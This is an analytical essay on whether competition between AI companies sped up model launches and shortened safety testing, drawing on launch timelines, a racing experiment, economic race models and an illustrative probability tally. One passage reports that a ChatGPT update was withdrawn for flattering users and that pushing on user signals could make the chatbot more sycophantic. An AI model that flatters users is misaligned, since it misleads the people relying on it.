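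Smaller updates are a better explanation for late 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the approach to safeguards as "largely the same" for both. That makes sense if the models are similar, but GPT-5.2 was a small step only by some measures. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that it beat GPT-5.1 by almost 5 percentage points on a programming benchmark. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for GPT-5 four months earlier.

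Pressure from investors is harder to rule out as a cause. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, equal to 75 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic expected to break even that year. A company with such losses has to keep raising money, so it would need to show growth even without competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic faced many of the same rivals, yet OpenAI increased its pace of launches far more, which fits the investor explanation. But two companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI also had more consumers to lose.

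Pressure from investors often reflects competition. Investors were paying for customers whom Google could take, and the Gemini chatbot's users had grown from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October. Demand from customers can also hurry a company. One of the testers told the Financial Times in April 2025, speaking of OpenAI's models, that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A monopolist might have responded to that demand in the same way, although its customers could not have switched to a rival while they waited.

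### Launches that followed a rival's move

| Rival's move | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google announces Bard, 6 February 2023 | 68 days |
| Google opens its I/O conference, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, 13 May | One day before |
| DeepSeek releases R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI launches o3-mini, 31 January, and deep research, 2 February | 11 and 13 days |
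| Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, 11 December | 23 days |

Close timing proves little by itself, because by 2025 there was nearly always a recent launch to react to. Anthropic and Google made eight major launches that year. If they had picked their dates at random, the chance of at least one falling in any given 23-day period would have been about 40 percent (1 − (1 − 23/365)⁸ ≈ 0.41). These four cases are also well known because they look like reactions. The details of each decision are therefore better evidence of causation than the timing.

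Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival changing what a company did. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let the public use it only in limited trials. In December 2022, its executives told employees that Google had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. But ChatGPT also led Google to declare a "code red", and Goldman (2025) recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of Search. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Google began giving the public access to Bard on 21 March 2023.

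Google had had the technology for almost two years, so a technical breakthrough probably doesn't explain why it changed its mind that winter. It may have done so partly because it learned from ChatGPT that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, and not only because it feared losing customers.

There is also evidence that Google became less cautious. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews. In April, Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled members of her own team who judged that Bard was not ready. Google still took some precautions, such as using a waiting list and labeling Bard an experiment. These events came before the June 2023 forecast, so they can't confirm it.

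**GPT-4o and Google's conference.** OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's biggest event of the year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and alleged that Sam Altman had moved the launch up from later in the year to get ahead of Google. The allegation is unproven, but it fits what employees had told The Washington Post a year earlier, that the May launch date was fixed.

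The GPT-4o launch provides the best evidence that competition affected safety work. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its safety team. If OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference, competition is why the team had only a week to test for catastrophic risks.

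**OpenAI after DeepSeek R1.** A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about DeepSeek by name, saying it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later the company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and two days after that it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

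However, Altman had written on 17 January, three days before R1, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks. It came out on schedule, with a system card, so DeepSeek's model cannot have shortened o3-mini's tests. The effect on deep research is less clear. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before launch, but it published the system card 23 days afterwards. Both launches followed R1, but the dates alone don't show that DeepSeek caused them, since OpenAI had already planned at least one.

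Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that on 1 December 2025 Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told employees to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents. A week later, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said on stage that much of the "code red" effort was about "starting to push on the rate at which we see improvement" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days after he spoke.

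OpenAI denied that the code red had set GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the company had been building the model for many months and that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Some customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman's memo. But BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch later in December and moved the date forward because of its competitors. Both accounts can be true, since competition from Google could have led OpenAI to finish GPT-5.2 two weeks early even though three weeks was too short to build it.

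Low (2025) adds that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Nothing in the account suggests that these employees were worried about safety. OpenAI published a system card on launch day, and Simo said the model had improved on almost every dimension of safety, including how it responded to users who might harm themselves.

If the code red reduced safety, it may have done so through how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* warns that making "better use of user signals", which the Wall Street Journal reported Altman wanted, could make the chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI had already withdrawn one overly flattering update that April. It is unknown whether the December push had the same effect.

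Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared (Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*), but his fear had already led him to redirect much of the company. He also postponed work on agents and advertising, which shows that a race can slow some products while speeding up others.

### An experiment on racing

Company launches have no control group, so some researchers have used laboratory experiments instead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

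The researchers had predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. When they then searched the data for other patterns, they found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result lost statistical significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice.

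This supports one part of the race story, in which one side's risk-taking encourages the other's. It can't show how much risk competition added, because nobody played without an opponent. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company with a board, lawyers and a safety team.

### What the formal models add

Economists' models of the race do allow a comparison with a world without one. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies passing through a critical period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies finish in 18 months when they race. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

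In the model, each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster brings its profits forward and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, which would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own losses. A company therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger to clear a hurdle:

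hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The term *κ* measures how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by *e* to the power *κ*.

Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 percent and *π* at one half, so the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus *κ*. He also assumes that racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capabilities. At that share, a month of delay removes about 8.3 percent of the danger, measured as cumulative hazard. The companies will settle at that share only if the hurdle is also about 8.3 percent, so Gan sets *κ* at about 7.5 percent to make up the difference.

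The racing speed was therefore an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then solved for how strong the contest had to be to make companies go that fast. He needed a *κ* of 0.082 for a racing share of 75 percent, and 0.061 when he assumed a share of 25 percent instead. Because the model can match all three speeds, it gives no evidence about which of them is real. The 69 months are a result, but they depend on the same assumptions. Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and they illustrate how a prize for being early could make companies go much faster than is best for them as a group.

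To test the model, someone would have to measure *κ* separately, for example from how many customers switch when a rival gets ahead, and then see whether it predicts how companies divide their computing power. Altman's second thoughts about Gemini 3 suggest that a short lead may be worth less than executives believe. But executives act on what they believe at the time, and those beliefs are hard to measure.

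Even in Gan's model, it is uncertain how much competition is to blame. If Gan removes the prize for speed first, 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the difference. The average of the two results falls from 65 to 44 percent when he lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 25 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, companies would go faster than the assumed racing speed even if being first won them nothing. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those are not estimates for a sudden 18-month leap. Executives who sincerely think the danger is small may therefore move fast even with little pressure from rivals.

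Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more companies share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, but so could a belief that their own company will be more careful than the rest.

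The two models differ on what happens when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that rivals slow down too if the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, which achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If that company slows down only a little, its rivals may speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model could provide some evidence on this once it is clear how OpenAI and Google respond.

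Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that rivalry does not always produce a race. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the leading company is ahead of safety research. The result depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead:

| Danger | What self-interested companies do |
|---|---|
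| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Race |
| Between the two limits | Race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Hold back, at least some of the time |

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, *α* is how much a company gains from its own progress, and *β* is how much it loses from its rival's progress. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the danger is a constant 0.3. If safety research moves at half speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. If it moves at nine tenths of full speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing forever is no longer worthwhile. When safety research is faster, companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

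The middle range of danger resembles the assurance game from the 2023 predictions. But at low danger, both companies earn more by racing than by holding back together, so neither would want an agreement to hold back. From outside, their launches might look the same as those of companies that wished they could stop. Fudenberg and Koh's model counts only the danger to the companies' own profits. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models from each other for longer, so outside access to unreleased models could support restraint as well as testing.

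### How much the evidence adds up to

Several weak signs can make a strong case together, but only if they don't all have the same cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with even odds that fear of rivals made a company noticeably faster or less careful. They then make five observations and estimate how likely each would be with and without that effect.

| Observation (all numbers invented) | Probability with a race | Probability without one | Ratio |
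|---|---|---|---|
| Launches come closer together | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Some tests get shorter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A launch closely follows a rival's | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The company's safety rules make exceptions for rivals | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Outside testers get better access | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply to 12 (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 0.5). Odds of 12 to 1 mean a probability of about 92 percent that there was a race.

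But the top three observations could easily share a cause. For example, the new way of training reasoning models let companies launch more often, which left less time to test each model and made any launch more likely to come soon after a rival's. If the three always happen together, they count as a single observation with a ratio of 2, and the odds fall to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. If they are less closely connected, the answer lies in between. For instance, if faster launches make each of the other two 90 percent likely with a race and 75 percent likely without one, the odds are about 4.3 to 1, or 81 percent.

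The exception for rivals may also deserve less weight. Jared Kaplan cited competitors when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but a company that wanted looser rules anyway might have given the same explanation. If such an exception had a probability of 0.4 without a race, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. If the top three observations were also fully dependent on one another, the odds would fall to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent.

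Another launch soon after a rival's would hardly change this estimate, because it would probably have the same cause as the earlier ones. A company's internal schedule would be far more informative if it showed the launch date planned before the rival's launch and the tests that staff cut to meet the new date.
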